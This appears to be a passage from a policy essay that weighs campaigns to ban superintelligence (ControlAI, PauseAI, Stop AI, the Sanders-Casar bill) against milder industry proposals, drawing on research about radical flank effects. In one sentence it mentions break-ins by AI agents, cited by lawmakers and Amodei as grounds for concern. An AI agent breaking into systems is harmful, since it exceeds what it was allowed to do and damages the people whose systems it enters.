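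Ministers have moved much less. According to Parallel Parliament, a minister told the Lords in February that the government would "legislate where necessary" without stifling innovation. In July, the government was planning a "regulation for growth Bill" to help the country benefit from AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers also hear far more from the industry and its supporters, with whom lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings in the 15 months to the end of 2025, against about one with ControlAI.

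### Ignorance or disagreement

Alfour explains the campaign's success by arguing that most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He divides lobbying into four steps: getting someone's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. He says persuasion is the easiest step because lawmakers care about staying alive. He therefore thinks organisations that worry about the Overton window are trying to solve the wrong problem.

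*Best practices already exist* makes the related argument that a crisis changes policy only if officials already understand the warning signs, and says that some officials in charge of AI don't know what a jailbreak is (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). That is plausible, but ignorance can't fully explain inaction, because about half of the new contacts who met ControlAI heard the argument and did not sign. Some may have agreed but kept quiet because of their party or job, while others were presumably unconvinced. Briefings also both inform and persuade, so ControlAI's figures can't separate the two effects.

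A reader of Alfour's post doubted that the signatures meant much. By his count, only 35 of the signatories sat in the 650-member House of Commons, and 33 MPs had signed an unrelated motion about AI in early February. He looked up five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. Another reader suggested that attention and information are enough to get a signature, but that passing a law to stop companies from making a great deal of money requires real persuasion. Alfour replied that he was aiming for a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. Sobel's bill and the letter that followed it fit that description better than the original statement did.

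To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for speed. The ranking depends on which supporters are counted, because ControlAI's Westminster supporters were split almost evenly between the two chambers, so only about 46 were MPs. The table compares this figure with three campaigns for which similar figures exist.

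| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per month | What they signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 3 | A statement on extinction and binding regulation |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | 3 | Support for a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 7 | Support for a referendum on EU membership |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 | A motion for a climate law |

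ControlAI gained support among MPs about as fast as Zero Hour and more slowly than the other two campaigns. That is still impressive, because the others campaigned on subjects every MP already knew. The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, also had at least three times as many parliamentary staff as ControlAI, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. It ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, which is a better measure of success than signatures.

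None of these comparisons shows whether talking about extinction helped. To find out, ControlAI would need to compare similar lawmakers who heard different messages. It could randomly assign lawmakers who agree to a meeting to hear first about either extinction or a more familiar danger, such as AI cyberattacks, and make the same request for binding regulation to both groups. If about half normally sign, 100 lawmakers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point difference. ControlAI has already briefed more than that many in Britain and Canada combined. A third group could hear the extinction warning with a request for a ban. Researchers would have to follow all the groups for a year or more to see who spoke, voted or proposed amendments.

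### How radicals could affect moderates

The sociologist Herbert Haines developed the idea of a radical flank effect in the 1980s, when he found that moderate American civil rights groups received more money as radical groups became prominent. The donors may have wanted to strengthen the moderates as an alternative to the radicals.

Calls for a ban on superintelligence could make moderate proposals look more reasonable. A legislator who considers audits heavy-handed may find them mild next to a ban enforced with 20-year prison sentences. Calls for a ban could also draw attention to the whole subject, which would help anyone with a proposal ready. But they could hurt moderates if people who dislike the radicals turn against everyone with similar concerns. That is more likely when people don't notice how the groups differ, in which case moderates also lose the benefit of the contrast.

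In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments, with 2,772 participants, on how radical groups affect support for moderate ones. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and another group whose aims and methods varied. Support for the moderate group rose when the other group used radical tactics such as violence or destroying property. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with them more. Radical aims without radical tactics did not have this effect.

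Radical tactics tend to hurt the groups that use them. In six earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and a colleague found that extreme protests reduced support for the movement responsible. The benefit to moderates therefore depends on the public seeing them as a separate group. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied mass non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 with goals such as overthrowing a government. They concluded that campaigns with a violent flank often succeeded, but seldom because of it, and violence may have kept ordinary people from taking part.

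The best-known field study is about Just Stop Oil, a British climate group whose supporters disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after that week. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that had not taken part, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which is consistent with a positive flank effect.

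The increase was only 2.6 percentage points, and the survey had no comparison group of people who were not exposed to the protests. A United Nations climate summit was also under way that week and could have increased sympathy for environmental groups. The result is good evidence that the protests did not cause a large backlash against moderates, but weaker evidence that they helped moderates.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

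Findings about climate activism may not apply to AI, partly because the campaigns differ in both tactics and demands. Just Stop Oil used disruptive tactics to seek a fairly moderate goal, an end to new licences for fossil fuels, whereas most campaigners for a ban on superintelligence make a radical demand through ordinary politics.

| | Ordinary tactics | Disruptive tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand | Lobbying for audits | Just Stop Oil |
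| Radical demand | PauseAI, ControlAI, the Sanders-Casar bill | Stop AI |

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants a worldwide pause on the most powerful AI until developers can make it safe. It organises lawful protests and helps politicians. An MP who opened a debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two PauseAI members for helping to prepare the debate, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). PauseAI also makes modest requests. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed its letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a voluntary safety commitment. At a protest about the alleged breach, speakers gave extinction as a main reason the commitment mattered.

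Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and its members have risked arrest by blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. It is the closest AI equivalent to the groups in the climate studies, but it is small, and far fewer people know of it than knew of Just Stop Oil, which limits the contrast it can provide with moderate proposals.

If the experiments by Simpson and colleagues apply to AI, the demands of PauseAI and the Sanders-Casar bill should neither help nor hurt moderate groups much. They might still affect moderate policies, but the experiments did not focus on those. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a ban fell sharply when respondents could choose guardrails instead, but nobody asked whether support for guardrails rises when a ban is also an option. Guardrails were already so popular that their support may have little room to rise. A gain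 of two or three points among the public would matter less than persuading a few reluctant legislators.

Contrast could also help moderates whom campaigners don't want to help. Friends of the Earth was the obvious moderate alternative to Just Stop Oil. In AI, the most visible people asking for milder rules run the companies building the technology. A voter alarmed by Stop AI might decide to trust Anthropic or OpenAI, and a legislator might settle for voluntary promises when they could have required audits.

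Violence would make guilt by association a much greater danger. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI, which said it was committed to non-violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how people in AI safety condemned a later attack on an AI company's chief executive, while some other opponents of AI celebrated it. The article suggests that the movement raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action. It also says that protests with carefully hedged demands, such as asking companies to pause if all the others do, have limited appeal.

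That criticism is a reason to give frightened people something lawful and useful to do. It isn't clearly a reason to prefer moderate demands, because a hedged demand is already moderate. Campaigners who say that AI may kill everyone have a particular reason to reject violence openly and often, since an unstable listener could take the warning as justification for it. They can do so without weakening the warning or the demand for a ban.

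### A ban bill and milder proposals in the same autumn

In the autumn of 2026, calls for a ban and milder proposals appeared within weeks of each other. This could look like a radical flank effect, in which the ban bill either made the companies' ideas seem reasonable or frightened the companies into offering something. The table lists the events in order.

| Date in 2026 | Calls for a ban | Milder proposals |
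|---|---|---|
| June | | Anthropic recommends compulsory independent evaluation |
| July | | Employees of AI companies ask for tools to control the pace; Illinois requires audits |
| September 3 | Sanders and Casar announce their bill | |
| September 8 | Sobel introduces the British bill | |
| September 12 | | Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing |
| September 23 | Sanders and Casar unveil the text of their bill | Technology chief executives urge the United Nations to act |
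| September 29 | | Six executives sign the White House accord |
| November 30 | | Amodei outlines a federal law; Altman and Brockman propose limits |

Several of the milder proposals came before the Sanders-Casar bill, so the bill can't have caused them. But earlier calls for a ban, such as the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, could have influenced them. The timing therefore doesn't rule out a flank effect, nor does it establish one for the proposals that came after the bill.

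Calls for a ban and milder proposals could have had the same cause. Amodei and the sponsors of the American bill all cited break-ins by AI agents, and in Britain an opinion piece on PoliticsHome used the Hugging Face incident to argue that the government should block superintelligence. If the incident made everyone more worried, people who already favoured a ban would have asked for one and companies would have asked for something milder, even if neither side had paid attention to the other.

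Moderates may also have helped the radicals, because a senator who wants to ban superintelligence is harder to dismiss when the people who build AI say that it could become uncontrollable. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, noted that some industry leaders were urging Congress to impose guardrails when the bill appeared. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported the bill together with the executives' appeal to the United Nations.

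Contrast with the bill seems to have shaped some people's arguments. Steinhauser, for example, called for a more measured approach than the bill, which is how a moderate would use a radical proposal. But Trump opposed new AI laws both before and after the bill appeared, and a proposal from two leading progressives could make Republicans associate AI safety with the left. A ban bill also may not lead to a milder law. The British government rejected the ban and went on planning a bill about growth.

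Researchers could answer part of the question cheaply by describing the Sanders-Casar bill to half of a sample, telling the other half nothing about it, and then asking everyone about compulsory audits. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 3,200 people, who would cost roughly $13,000 to $26,000 to recruit at the rates in Social Change Lab's proposal. Researchers should report the results separately for Republicans and Democrats, but they would need a larger sample to compare the parties reliably.

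A survey can't show why the executives or the White House acted as they did. That would take drafts, messages or participants' accounts showing that someone offered more, or refused to offer anything, because a ban was under discussion.
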